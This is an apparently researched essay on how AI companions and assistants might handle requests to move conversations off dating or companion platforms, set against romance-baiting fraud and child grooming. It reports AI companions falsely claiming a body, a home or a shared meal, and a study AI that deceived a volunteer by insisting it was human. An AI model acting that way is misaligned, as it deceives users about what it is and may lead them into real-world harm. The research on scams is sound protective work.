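# How AI agents and companions should handle moving relationships off-platform

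## What it means to move a relationship off-platform

Moving a relationship off-platform means continuing it somewhere other than the app or website where it began. This is an ordinary part of dating, as when two people match on an app, chat there for a few days, then swap phone numbers and meet for coffee. Criminals also want to move relationships off-platform, including fraudsters who practise romance-baiting (building affection over weeks, then steering the victim into a fake investment) and adults who groom children (building a relationship with a child in order to abuse them). AI systems now receive, make and pass on requests to move off-platform, so the companies behind them have to decide how the systems should respond.

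### The terms

A platform is the service where two parties first talk, such as Tinder or an app for talking to an AI character, and its rules, records and reporting tools cover that talk. Moving a relationship off-platform means shifting it to another app, to phone or email, or to meeting in person. People often don't make this switch all at once. *Romantic relationship initiation and escalation through mobile dating apps*, a study based on 37 interviews with dating app users, found that they combined several channels rather than simply switching from the app to meeting face to face.

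A companion is an AI product, or a persona on a general chatbot, that keeps up a continuing personal relationship with a user. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and six had theirs with a general chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). California's SB 243, a law of October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). The law excludes customer service bots, game characters that talk only about the game, and smart speakers that keep up no relationship.

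An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a user, for example by sending messages or arranging meetings. One product can be both a companion and an agent. The operator is the company that provides an AI system to users, whether or not it built the underlying model.

AI disclosure means telling a person that they are talking to an AI, either with a label or when they ask. SB 243 requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the companion for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours. The European Union's AI Act also includes a duty to inform users. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, doubt that a single notice is enough for products that invite long, intimate conversations.

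End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the service carrying it. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that the messaging app uses it by default, that the sender's phone locks each message before sending it, and that only the recipient has the key.

### Who asks whom

A request to move can run in three directions.

- A user asks a companion for its phone number. She has talked to it every evening for two months and would like to text it from work, as she texts her friends.
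- A companion invites a user to visit. It tells him that it lives across town and has dinner ready, and he asks for the address.
- A dating match asks to switch to WhatsApp. The user met him through her AI assistant, which wrote the first messages, and he says that he hardly ever opens the dating app.

The companion asked about its number only has to answer, but the companion with dinner ready raised the matter itself, and its operator has to explain why. With the dating match, the relationship is between two humans, and the AI assists one of them. It could pass the request on, attach a warning or decline to hand over the number. An agent with broad permissions could also send the number without asking her.

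### What changes when the conversation leaves

While the match was writing on Tinder, its software and staff could look at his messages. Tinder's *Safety tips* give this as the reason to stay, and add that people who mean harm often push early for a switch to texting, email, a call or another app. Tinder has a business interest in keeping people on Tinder, but RAINN's *Tips for safer dating online and in person* (2025), from an American organisation against sexual violence, contain the same advice, because dating platforms typically offer protections and reporting tools that other channels lack. Once the pair move to WhatsApp, WhatsApp cannot read their messages or listen to their calls. A moderation filter, software that scores messages for harmful content and flags or blocks them, therefore has nothing to score on WhatsApp's servers.

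Users can still report someone after moving off-platform, but the report contains less information. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, the company receives the last five messages the reported person sent, their ID, and the time and type of each message. Five messages may be enough to show a crude threat, but the last five from a fraud that took six weeks to build could look like small talk.

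Following the advice to stay on a dating app doesn't always help a user keep evidence. eSafety's *Meeting for a date or hook up*, guidance from Australia's online safety regulator, tells people to save their app conversations before a first meeting, because some dating apps still remove all evidence of contact once one person has unmatched or blocked the other. On WhatsApp, the chat stays in the user's list after a block until she deletes it, so moving there may leave her with a better copy. But the companies have less of the conversation, since Tinder has only the messages sent before the move and WhatsApp has none of the text unless she reports the other person.

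Moving off-platform also weakens the link between account and person. Tinder offers Photo Verification and, in some markets, Face Check, both meant to tie a profile to a real face. A WhatsApp contact is a phone number and whatever picture its owner chose. Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* lists the device and the internet address of the last connection among the data the company holds, but these don't help a user tell whether the person writing to them is the person in the photos.

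Tinder can ban the match from its own app but cannot remove him from a WhatsApp chat. It does accept reports of harmful behaviour during or after a meeting in person, so it can still ban him for conduct elsewhere, based on what she reports and any screenshots she kept. WhatsApp can ban him too. Childline, a British counselling service for young people, tells children that reporting someone there may lead to a ban but will not delete photos the person has already saved. No company is present when the pair meet in person. For that meeting, Tinder advises choosing a public place, telling a friend the plan and arranging one's own way home.

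Much of this works differently when the other party is an AI, because a model has to read a message to reply to it. A companion's operator therefore still handles the user's messages after a move to a new channel, unless the user runs the model on a private machine. For example, eSafety's *What is WhatsApp?* notes that Meta's chatbot is available inside WhatsApp. When a business uses Meta's AI to help answer its customers, Meta receives those chats, and WhatsApp does not count them as end-to-end encrypted. The operator's filters and records can therefore survive the move, but the first app's on-screen notices and controls may be lost if the operator does not rebuild them on the second.

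### What people gain

Many people move off-platform mainly for privacy. When a couple leaves a dating app, they escape its message scanning but also lose the protection it gives them. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, warns in its review of Tinder that automated tools may filter chats, that staff may read them and that the conversations help train the tools. It also acknowledges that the scanning has apparently reduced inappropriate messages. People look for more private channels without any criminal intent. In *Social Media Journeys*, Solomonik and Heuer (2025) asked 32 visitors to a German science festival to draw maps of the services they had joined and left. Several had moved from WhatsApp to Telegram, Signal or Threema for security reasons.

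Moving to a messenger built for calling can also protect users, because it makes talking easier, and a call can expose an impostor who would have gone unnoticed in weeks of typing. Tinder recommends a phone or video call as a screening tool before a first date and tells users to be wary of a match who won't call or meet.

Independence from the company is harder to put a value on, but dating app users evidently care about it. Broeker (2022), in *Hierarchies of intimacy in everyday life*, spent 13 months with users of Tinder, Bumble and OkCupid in Berlin and found that courtship there centred on moving from the dating app to a messenger such as WhatsApp. Most users kept their dating app notifications off, so moving to WhatsApp, where notifications were on, let a potential partner reach them more easily during the day. The move also signalled interest in a way that a swipe did not, and it put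 some distance between the couple and the algorithm that had matched them. An AI that treats every request to change platforms as a warning sign would misread one of the main ways these people showed that they liked each other.

Most people who move a relationship with another person off-platform want to meet in person. An AI companion's user may want some of the same things they do, such as a proper voice call or a place for the companion in her phone contacts, but she can't meet the companion in person.

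### An invitation that nobody can keep

A human who proposes coffee on Saturday can turn up, but an AI companion has no body or address, so its invitation is false from the start unless both sides know it is fiction. Humans make false invitations too. A fraudster may promise a visit for months, and people can only tell his promise from an honest one by waiting or making a video call. A companion's operator, by contrast, knows in advance that the product cannot keep any appointment it makes.

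Phone numbers are different because an operator can connect a companion to a phone line or messaging app. The companion can then truthfully tell the woman who wants to text from work how to reach it. If it has no number and makes one up, it gives her false information, and the number may belong to a stranger.

Users can receive invitations of this kind without seeking them. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues followed a script to explore five widely used companion apps as a new user would. Of their 171 notes on humanlike design, 46 described a character presented as able to act in the physical world. Characters proposed watching a film, going out for coffee or taking a walk together. The app Paradot gave its characters a job and a home city, much like a dating profile. On Linky, where human users and AI characters both send messages, the notifications did not make clear whether a message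 came from a person or an AI. The sessions were short, so the counts do not measure how often a long-term user would receive such a proposal.

Whether these invitations deceive depends on what the user takes them to be. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a novel is a prop in a game of make-believe, as a cup can be a stethoscope when children play doctor. People can feel real emotion inside the game without believing that the story is real. A chatbot's text can also be a prop. A user who treats it as one reads "Dinner is ready, come over" as a line in a story he is helping to write, and he is no more deceived than a reader of romance novels.

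The same paper describes the weakness of this defence, which is that companions are "leaky" fiction. The chat window looks nearly identical to the ones people use with friends, and the character remembers earlier conversations and can comment on the user's actual surroundings. Two women in Chen and Hiniker's study reacted very differently to companions that seemed to reach into the real world. One, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place, and it recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she later found. The companion claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made this up but still felt less alone. The other asked whether her companion would find her if it came into the real world. It said it would, right away, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". A study of sixteen volunteers cannot show which reaction is more common, and operators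 cannot assume that users will react like the first woman.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) offers a usable test. It places a chatbot that claims humanlikeness, agency and selfhood at Level 3, and one that corrects the user and is open about the illusion at Level 1. When the man asks for the address, the companion keeps the dinner a story if it replies that it is an AI and there is no apartment, but makes it a lie if it gives a street name. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues more broadly that reading chatbots as fiction offers insight but does not resolve the ethical concerns. That seems right for meetings, because a man who travels to meet a chatbot is acting in the real world, whatever anyone meant by the story. In 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a chatbot persona and died after a fall on the way.

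### Where people disagree

There are four main positions on these cases. Some people would keep strangers' conversations on the platform, at least early on, because moderation and records can protect them there. Others would have the AI warn adults but let them leave, because people should decide how to conduct their own relationships. For AI companions, some would rule out ever offering contact elsewhere or proposing a meeting, because users can easily believe such offers are real. Others would let users take a companion to other channels, as long as those channels exist and the companion is still disclosed as an AI there.

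They differ on five questions. How much can we infer about someone's intent from a request to move? Can software detect dangerous requests in time, and do people heed the warnings? How far may an agent go in contacting others for its user? Who can still oversee a conversation after it leaves the platform? And should the law ban particular outputs, such as a companion's invitation to visit, or require safeguards and leave the wording to operators?

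## The case for keeping strangers' conversations on the platform

People who want strangers to stay on the platform, at least early on, argue that this hurts fraudsters more than honest users. An honest dating match loses very little by waiting a week for a phone number, while a fraudster who has to stay on the dating app can lose his account at any moment, along with every conversation he has there. Supporters conclude that strangers should keep talking where they met until they have good reason to trust each other, and that AI systems should not help them leave sooner. For children, they want a rule that no AI should ever help move a child to another channel.

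### What regulators and police advise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, describes a typical romance scam in which the request to leave the platform comes near the start. You meet someone on a dating site, and soon they want to "email, call, or message you off the platform". Then they declare true love, say they live far away and ask for money. Military Consumer, a US government advice site for service members, gives nearly the same account. Australia's Scamwatch and Washington DFI, the financial regulator of Washington State, both list requests to switch to private messaging and requests for secrecy as warning signs. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Love is in the air and online, but so are cybercriminals* gives WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram as examples of apps that scammers want to move to.

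Police agencies add that the request tends to come quickly. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, warn against anyone who "quickly moves conversations to encrypted messaging platforms", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Don’t Get Swept Off Your Feet by Romance Fraud, IRS Warns*. The FBI's *New Verification Schemes Target Users of Online Dating Platforms* (2024) describes a fraud that exploits people's caution. The fraudster meets someone on a dating app, tries to move them to an encrypted service and, as the news site The Record reported, sends a link to a "free" identity check, supposedly for safety. The check signs the victim up for costly monthly payments and collects personal details that the criminals can use again. In a notice before Valentine's Day 2026, the FBI described a Massachusetts man who lost $1 million after a woman he met online persuaded him to switch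 to an encrypted app and make several "investments".

Most of these agencies treat moving off-platform as one warning sign among several, and their firmest warnings are about money. The FTC tells people never to send money or gifts to a sweetheart they haven't met in person, but it doesn't tell them never to give out a phone number. Tinder and RAINN go further and advise users to stay on the app while they get to know someone. Justifying an on-platform default therefore requires showing that the move itself helps the criminal, not just that it is a warning sign.

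### What the move does for a romance-baiter

The best evidence on that comes from people who worked in the scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports on interviews held between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 had senior or specialist roles, such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also interviewed five victims and identified more than 500 suspected scam sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

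One paper divides the fraud into three stages: hook, line and sinker. During the hook, workers contact large numbers of people through dating profiles, social media and texts supposedly sent to a wrong number. They find out early who has money and who seems open to a new relationship, and drop the rest. They then encourage the promising targets to move to an encrypted app, citing privacy.

So the request to move off the platform comes early, and it goes to people the operation has already judged worth weeks of work. To them, it can look just like the sign of interest that Broeker's dating app users in Berlin gave one another by moving to WhatsApp.

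In the line, the long middle stage, a worker writes to the target every day for weeks or months, takes an interest in their life and plays a character who is usually attractive and wealthy. The worker gradually brings up investing as something the character is good at and would be glad to teach. In the sinker, a senior colleague takes over and steers the victim to a fake investment site. The site shows large gains and often pays out a small real withdrawal, so the victim puts in more. When the victim tries to withdraw a larger sum, the scammers invent fees or account problems to get more money.

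Moving the conversation off the dating app early helps the scammer avoid detection. The app keeps only the opening messages, which in this fraud are mostly small talk, and the scammer brings up investment weeks later. A moderator who had the whole conversation could see a new acquaintance start giving investment advice. She could also compare it with the account's other conversations, and might find the same life story in thirty of them.

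A ban is also far less effective once the conversation has moved off the platform. If Tinder bans a scammer who has been talking to a match there for three weeks, he loses the conversation and the work he put into it. If they moved to WhatsApp on the third day, he can continue the conversation, and the victim may never learn of the ban.

This loss matters to a syndicate because most of its labour goes into conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The remaining 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. The balance may differ elsewhere, but all the insiders described the same handover, in which low-level workers build the trust and senior ones take the money. The syndicate has thus already paid for a half-built relationship, and a platform that can destroy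 it in the third week makes the business more expensive.

Gressel and colleagues also describe the move as the start of the victim's isolation. Patrick Wyman, an FBI agent who has worked on about 300 romance fraud cases, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that these fraudsters try to separate their targets from relatives and friends who might spot the deception. A woman who switches to WhatsApp can still talk to her sister, but she loses the platform's oversight, and it was the only outsider that could see the conversation without her showing it. The switch also gets her used to the idea that the relationship needs privacy.

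One gap in the argument is that many of these frauds don't begin on a platform that would protect the victim. A wrong-number text arrives on the victim's phone, so there is no dating app to stay on. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), nearly 60% of people who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 said that it started on social media. For scams of all kinds that began on social media, people reported the largest losses from Facebook, with WhatsApp and Instagram a distant second and third. Advice to stay on the platform does little to help someone who first met the scammer on WhatsApp.

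A company can also have the messages and still fail to notice the fraud. Standard moderation filters missed romance-baiting when Gressel and colleagues tested them. For now, the benefit of staying on the platform depends heavily on users reporting fraud, staff reading the reports, and records linking one victim's complaint to another's.

### How much money is at stake

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, received 23,159 complaints of confidence or romance fraud in 2025 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). An FBI summary puts the losses at $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, out of $20.877 billion for all internet crime.

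That category probably misses much of the romance-baiting, because a fraud that starts with affection and ends on a fake trading site can also count as investment fraud. Investment fraud was the costliest category by far, with 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) attributes $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams and describes scammers who win a target's trust, then move the conversation to a messaging platform. Some of those cases never involved romance or friendship, so romance-baiting losses are somewhere between the totals for the two categories, but nobody has published a figure.

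In May 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that romance scam losses reported to it had risen by 22% in 2025. Its notice gives the total as $1.48 million, which must be a slip for billion, because losses for the first nine months alone exceeded $1.16 billion. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* takes that nine-month figure from FTC data covering 55,604 complaints, an average of about $21,000 each. The median loss in the third quarter was $2,218, so a typical victim loses a couple of thousand dollars, while a minority lose enough to raise the average to nearly ten times the median.

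Both agencies count only part of the problem. The FTC cites a study in which just 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC also collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown. The two agencies' totals cannot be added together, because one victim may report to both.

The more serious limit for this debate is that neither agency publishes how many of these victims had left the platform where they met the scammer. The figures show that the harm is large, so a week's delay would be a minor inconvenience by comparison if it prevented even a modest share of that harm, but they don't show what share it would prevent.

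### When an AI builds the trust

Scam operations already use AI for much of their writing. In 34 interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted from late 2024, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies. None described a compound that had handed the whole line stage to AI, and insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper. The FBI's annual report for 2025, published in April 2026, was the first with a section on AI-related scams. Security Boulevard reports the totals for all types of AI-related fraud as 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses.

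Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial to find out whether an AI could do the trust-building itself. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that it involved chatting with two partners over WhatsApp. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a human and the other was an AI. They agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both partners followed a plan that the researchers had adapted from real scams, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

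Twenty-two volunteers finished the study. They trusted the AI more than the human on a combined score from several standard questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely to appear by chance if the two were equally trusted). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but not by enough to rule out chance. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. When asked to install an app, 46% installed the one the AI suggested and 18% installed the human's, or roughly ten people and four.

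Because each person rated both partners, the result can't come from having more trusting people in one group. There are other reasons for caution:

- The volunteers came mainly from one university's community and its networks, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out.
- The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence.
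- The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.
- Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, and a week is much shorter than most of these frauds.

The AI also ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, which companies have since replaced with far more capable ones. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current AI, which can probably do more than the AI tested.

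The trial did not test moving off-platform either, since everyone was on WhatsApp from the first day and the researchers allowed no contact elsewhere. Its relevance to the on-platform view is more indirect. Supporters of letting adults decide for themselves assume that a user can form a reasonable opinion of the person she is talking to. Several volunteers wondered whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. One asked the AI outright whether "he" was using AI to write his answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. 20 of the 22 correctly identified which partner was the AI, but only after the researchers had told them that one was.

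If people are this unreliable at judging whether a match is genuine, their judgment is a weak basis for deciding that it is safe to leave the platform. Someone who stays benefits from other people's complaints about the same account, even if she suspects nothing herself.

### Why the rule is stricter for children

Researchers have described grooming in stages too. Rachel O'Connell's 2003 typology, which drew on time she spent in chat rooms posing as a child, begins with the adult forming a friendship and then a closer relationship. He next assesses the risk of getting caught, for instance by asking where the computer is and who else uses it. In the exclusivity stage, he presents the relationship as a special bond that the child must keep secret. He turns to sex only after that. Adults can skip stages or change their order.

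In 2007, Loreen Olson and colleagues proposed a theory of luring in which the adult gains access to a child, builds trust by deception, and uses that trust to groom and isolate the child before making a sexual approach. Isolation in their theory means both getting the child alone and weakening the child's ties to family and friends.

Moving to another app can help someone hide a relationship and isolate the other person. A parent may have set up controls on a game and may occasionally check its chat, but not know about the account the child opened last week on a messenger. The adult who suggested the messenger has also given the child a first secret to keep. *We're urging tech giants to act*, by the British children's charity NSPCC, describes perpetrators who create several profiles and manipulate young users into engaging with them across different platforms. The charity quotes a 14-year-old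 who told Childline, the helpline it runs, that someone a few years older had flirted with them online and was now insisting on nude pictures. The child felt tricked, but was afraid of what he might do if blocked.

The charity's 2025 figures come from 44 UK police forces, which recorded 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year. Among forces with comparable data, the number had almost doubled since 2017/18, when the offence took effect. Girls made up 80% of the victims whose gender police knew, and the youngest victim was a four-year-old boy. Of the 2,111 cases where police could identify the platform, 40% took place on Snapchat, 9% on WhatsApp, and 9% on Facebook and Instagram.

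These shares can't show that groomers move children to private messaging apps. Police could name no platform for about 71% of the offences, so Snapchat's 40% is under 12% of the total. A popular app will also see more offences because more children use it. Most importantly, the offence is the sexual communication, and the figures don't include the history of the relationship that led to it. If a man met a girl in a game and sent her sexual messages on Snapchat, the case could be recorded under Snapchat alone, just as it would be if he had met her there.

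To measure how often abusers move children to another app, researchers would need to know where each child and abuser first spoke, who suggested leaving, and when the abuse began. They would also need to know how often children move to another app with friends who mean them no harm, which must be very common.

The case for child-safety rules doesn't depend on that measurement. An adult is entitled to take the risk of giving a stranger her number, but a ten-year-old can't weigh that risk, and an adult stranger has no claim to private contact with a ten-year-old that needs balancing against it.

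Roblox, a gaming platform where children play and chat with other users, has a section in its *Community Standards* headed "Directing Users Off-Platform". It bans sharing links and QR codes, disguising links to evade detection, and encouraging others to visit external sites that the company has not approved. Users under 13 may not even view links. The standards also prohibit grooming and any attempt to start a romantic relationship on the service.

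According to a guide from Roblox, its chat filters block personal information and instructions for moving off the platform, with stricter settings for under-13s. Users cannot send each other images or videos. Only users who have passed an age check can chat without filters, and only with eligible contacts. Roblox also says that it reports people who break its rules to other chat and social media companies. These reports partly address the complaint that a banned adult will simply start again elsewhere, but only if the other company acts on them and can recognise him.

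The NSPCC does not rely on keeping children on one platform. It recommends limits on which children adult accounts can search for and how many people those accounts can contact, tools on a child's phone that detect nude images before the child shares them, and analysis of metadata (such as when and how someone uses a service, but not the content of their messages). It argues that companies need to introduce these measures together. A ban on moving conversations off-platform is one of several barriers, and it does little to protect a child who was groomed on Snapchat from the start.

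### The platforms' own interest

Platforms also make money by keeping people on them, so a critic can fairly ask whether the safety advice is really meant to protect that income. Roblox's standards, for example, forbid users both to send each other to other platforms and to avoid Roblox's payment systems and fees.

Supporters of keeping strangers' conversations on the platform can reply that the FTC, the FBI, Scamwatch and RAINN also warn about early requests to leave, though these organizations earn nothing when a couple stays on Tinder. A company's financial motive doesn't make its advice wrong, but it is a reason to check how far the safety argument extends. The argument supports a delay while two people are strangers. Once they have met several times and know each other's friends, it gives Tinder no reason to discourage them from texting.

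The argument also obliges the company to keep records and act on reports, because those protections are its reason for asking people to stay on the platform. A dating app that deletes all evidence of contact after an unmatch doesn't give users the protection that was supposed to justify staying.

### What an AI would do under this view

Take the woman whose AI assistant wrote her first messages to a dating match. On the third day, he says that he hardly ever opens the dating app and asks for her WhatsApp number. An assistant that followed the on-platform view would tell her about the request, explain why it would not yet send the number or write a reply agreeing to the switch, and offer to continue the conversation in the app. She could still send the number herself, since the assistant would only be declining to do it for her.

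It is hard to say when "early" ends. None of the regulators or police agencies gives a number of days, and a fixed number would work badly against people willing to spend months on one target. It makes more sense to wait for something that is hard to fake. A video call can catch a careless impostor, but the assistant should not rely on one alone. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported routine use of synthetic media, such as short "verification" calls with a swapped face.

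Meeting in person is a much better test, but it is also an off-platform move. A rule that made the assistant obstruct a first coffee in a public place would block the best way to expose a romance-baiter, who can almost never turn up. A sensible rule would delay the move to private messaging but let the two people arrange a public meeting inside the app.

The assistant may also be working for the person who wants to move the conversation. Refusing to help a user write a message inviting a match to WhatsApp will inconvenience many honest people and barely hinder a scammer, who can write that one sentence himself. The insiders used AI for the weeks of translated and polished conversation before and after the invitation. The rule gives little protection when applied to the sender, and its supporters would do better to focus on the person receiving the request.

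With a child, the AI would always refuse to help move a conversation with a stranger off the platform. It would not pass the child's contact details to someone the child had met online, write or translate an invitation to another app, or explain how to get a username past a chat filter. It would say no without scolding and suggest talking to a parent or another trusted adult. It could still put the child in touch with Childline, since that doesn't give a stranger a private way to contact the child.

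Keeping strangers' conversations on the platform will sometimes stop two eleven-year-olds who met in a game and only want to talk somewhere more convenient. Their parents can exchange details for them, though the children lose some independence. A more awkward problem is that an AI often doesn't know the user's age. Roblox deals with this by keeping the filters on for everyone who has not passed an age check. An assistant on a service without age checks would have to go by what users tell it and how they write, and would sometimes treat an adult as a child.

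An assistant that declines to help move a conversation off the platform should still help someone who has already moved one. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises fraud victims to save messages, usernames, phone numbers and payment records, to contact their bank immediately if they have sent money, and to report the scammer to both the authorities and the dating app where they met. The report to the app may be the only way its operator learns what happened after they left, and the scammer's account there may still be open.

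## The case for warning adults and letting them leave

Most people join a dating app hoping to meet someone and continue the relationship off it. *Should we meet in person or on Facetime?* (Sumner, Ramirez and Herrera, 2024) cites Pew Research Center estimates that 30% of American adults have tried online dating, 23% have gone on a date with someone they met that way, and 12% have formed a serious relationship. So about three in four of those who tried it went on a date. People who would let adults leave argue that keeping a couple on the app defeats the purpose of joining. They accept that fraudsters want to move their targets early, but think that an adult who knows this should still choose where she talks, and that an AI working for her should help her choose well.

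John Stuart Mill gave a classic version of this position in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should tell him so and let him decide. Giving a dating match a phone number is risky but usually turns out fine, so by Mill's reasoning no one should do more than warn the person. Mill did not extend this freedom to children.

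### How long to wait before meeting

Waiting might also harm the relationship. The communication researcher Joseph Walther argued in 1996 that people who know each other only through text can come to like each other more than they would in person. The writer has time to edit her messages to show her best side. The reader assumes the best about what she leaves out, and his warm replies encourage her to keep presenting herself that way. If they wait weeks to meet, his impression of her has that long to grow before he can test it in person.

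Ramirez and Zhang (2007), in *When Online Meets Offline*, tested this idea in an experiment with partners who met in person early, late or not at all. Those who stayed online reported the most intimacy and attraction. Among those who met, meeting early helped the relationship modestly, while meeting late had a stronger, harmful effect.

Ramirez, Sumner and colleagues (2015), in *When Online Dating Partners Meet Offline*, then surveyed a national sample of 433 daters, all of whom had been on an in-person date in the past year, according to HuffPost. Those who met after a short period of online contact tended to report a better first meeting, including a warmer sense of the other person and more hope for the relationship. Beyond a tipping point, which the researchers put at 17 to 23 days, longer contact was associated with a worse first meeting, though Ramirez told HuffPost not to treat that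 range as a hard rule. The daters were describing past dates, and people who put off meeting may have been less keen from the start.

Later studies only partly support the result. Sumner and colleagues surveyed 298 American daters who had recently had a first meeting, either in person or by video. Those who had waited a moderate time were the most likely to find their match's looks and behaviour as they expected. But the delay had no detectable link to how much daters liked their match or how they rated the relationship's prospects. Delay, photos, phone calls and the choice of video or in-person meeting together explained only about 5% of the differences in how well matches met expectations. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2015 survey, so this was not an independent check.

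Sharabi (2015), in *Modality Switching in Online Dating*, used a stronger design because she surveyed people before and after the date and collected the messages they had sent. *What predicts first date success?*, a journal article on the research, reports that 186 people answered the first survey and 94 the second. Attraction fell on average after the meeting, as Walther's theory predicts, but the number of days people waited to meet did not predict any of her five measures of success. People who wrote more to their match saw a smaller drop in attraction and were keener to meet again, perhaps because they had a more accurate picture of the person. Sharabi tested more than two dozen possible predictors, so some of her positive findings may be due to chance.

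These studies give little reason to object to a week's delay. Daters in Sumner and colleagues' survey waited almost 13 days on average before they first saw and heard their match live. The research measures the time until that meeting but doesn't test whether it is better for a couple to spend it on Tinder or WhatsApp.

Months of typing without meeting are a reason to worry, since a romance-baiter depends on the other person never checking their impression face to face. Video seems to work well as a first test between honest people. In the same survey, 36% had their first live conversation by video, and they were no more likely than the others to find that their match differed from what they expected. Some of the people interviewed for *Romantic relationship initiation and escalation through mobile dating apps* changed channels partly to verify who they were talking to, so a request to move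 off the platform can be a safety check.

### Intimate talk on a company's servers

The privacy argument applies however the date goes. People tell a promising match about their health, their sexual tastes, their last marriage and the evenings when they are home alone. A company that stores those messages can lose them to hackers, share them with other firms or let its staff read them. The Mozilla Foundation's warning about Tinder chats concerns the company's ordinary practice, not a breach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has long campaigned for end-to-end encryption because a company can't leak or hand over the contents of messages it can't read.

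Dating services have exposed their users before. In 2015, hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. In 2021, a Catholic newsletter used commercially available location data linked to Grindr, a dating app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, to expose a senior American priest, who resigned. The location data would have given him away even if he had held every chat on an encrypted messenger. Moving a conversation protects what people say from then on, but it doesn't hide that they had an account or erase what they wrote earlier.

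For some users that partial protection matters a great deal. A man whose family would throw him out for being gay has good reason not to leave months of messages with a dating company, and he shouldn't have to explain this to an AI before it will help him. A woman who has left a violent husband may want a channel that keeps no lasting record, but if he can still get into her phone, he can read an encrypted chat as easily as she can. A new match who has her phone number could also use it to trace her. She may be safest on a messenger that hides her number and deletes old messages, and an assistant that knows this can help her far more than one that tells her to stay on the dating app.

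People make such judgements for themselves. One festival visitor in Solomonik and Heuer's study had joined Telegram "because of data security", then moved to Signal after deciding it was safer.

### What a platform earns by keeping people in

If platforms lose money when people leave, users have reason to be sceptical of advice to stay. The best evidence comes from online marketplaces for freelance work, which usually take a cut of each payment. When a client and a freelancer meet on such a site and then deal directly, economists call it disintermediation.

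*Trust and Disintermediation*, by Grace Gu and Feng Zhu, reports a randomised trial in which an online freelance marketplace changed a feature to increase trust between clients and freelancers. This appears to be the trial they registered as *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (2018), whose entry lists more than 10,000 people and a run of under four weeks in early 2015. Clients became more likely to hire high-quality freelancers, which raised the platform's revenue. But once trust was high enough, more clients and freelancers bypassed the platform, which offset the gain.

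A second study, *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2021), examined what happens when leaving a platform gets harder. After China blocked Skype in October 2017, Gu compared freelancers in mainland China with similar ones in nearby places where Skype still worked, such as Hong Kong and Taiwan. Over the next six months, the platform's total charge per job for the mainland freelancers rose by an estimated 27.5%, and hours per job by 33.3%. Gu measured the wish to leave with the platform's own software, which scans users' chats for words suggesting that they plan to deal elsewhere. So at least one company was already monitoring messages to protect its fees, with the same kind of tool that a dating app might use to catch fraudsters.

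Some people stay on a platform even when they could leave it. In *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-Initiated Disintermediation*, undercover buyers asked sellers on a service platform to deal outside it, and 51.7% were willing. Sellers were more willing when the platform couldn't monitor the conversation, but a larger saving on commission made no clear difference. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Wants to Ditch the Middleman. Or Do They?* (2024) describes a study of a Moscow housecleaning app that charged markups of up to 40%. Researchers used the cleaners' location data to look for secret return visits. After their last booked job, cleaners were near a former client's home only about 2% of the time, about the same as between ordinary bookings. Robert Bray, one of the researchers, suspects that people letting a stranger into their home want the security of a platform.

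Differences between dating and freelance work weaken the comparison. A marketplace loses ten fees when a client hires the same designer ten times outside it. Dating apps don't charge a fee on each conversation, so they lose none when a couple switch to WhatsApp, and a couple who fall in love will cancel their subscriptions anyway. A dating company still has reasons to want them back in the app each evening, such as showing them adverts and selling them extra features, but none of these studies measured what it loses when they leave.

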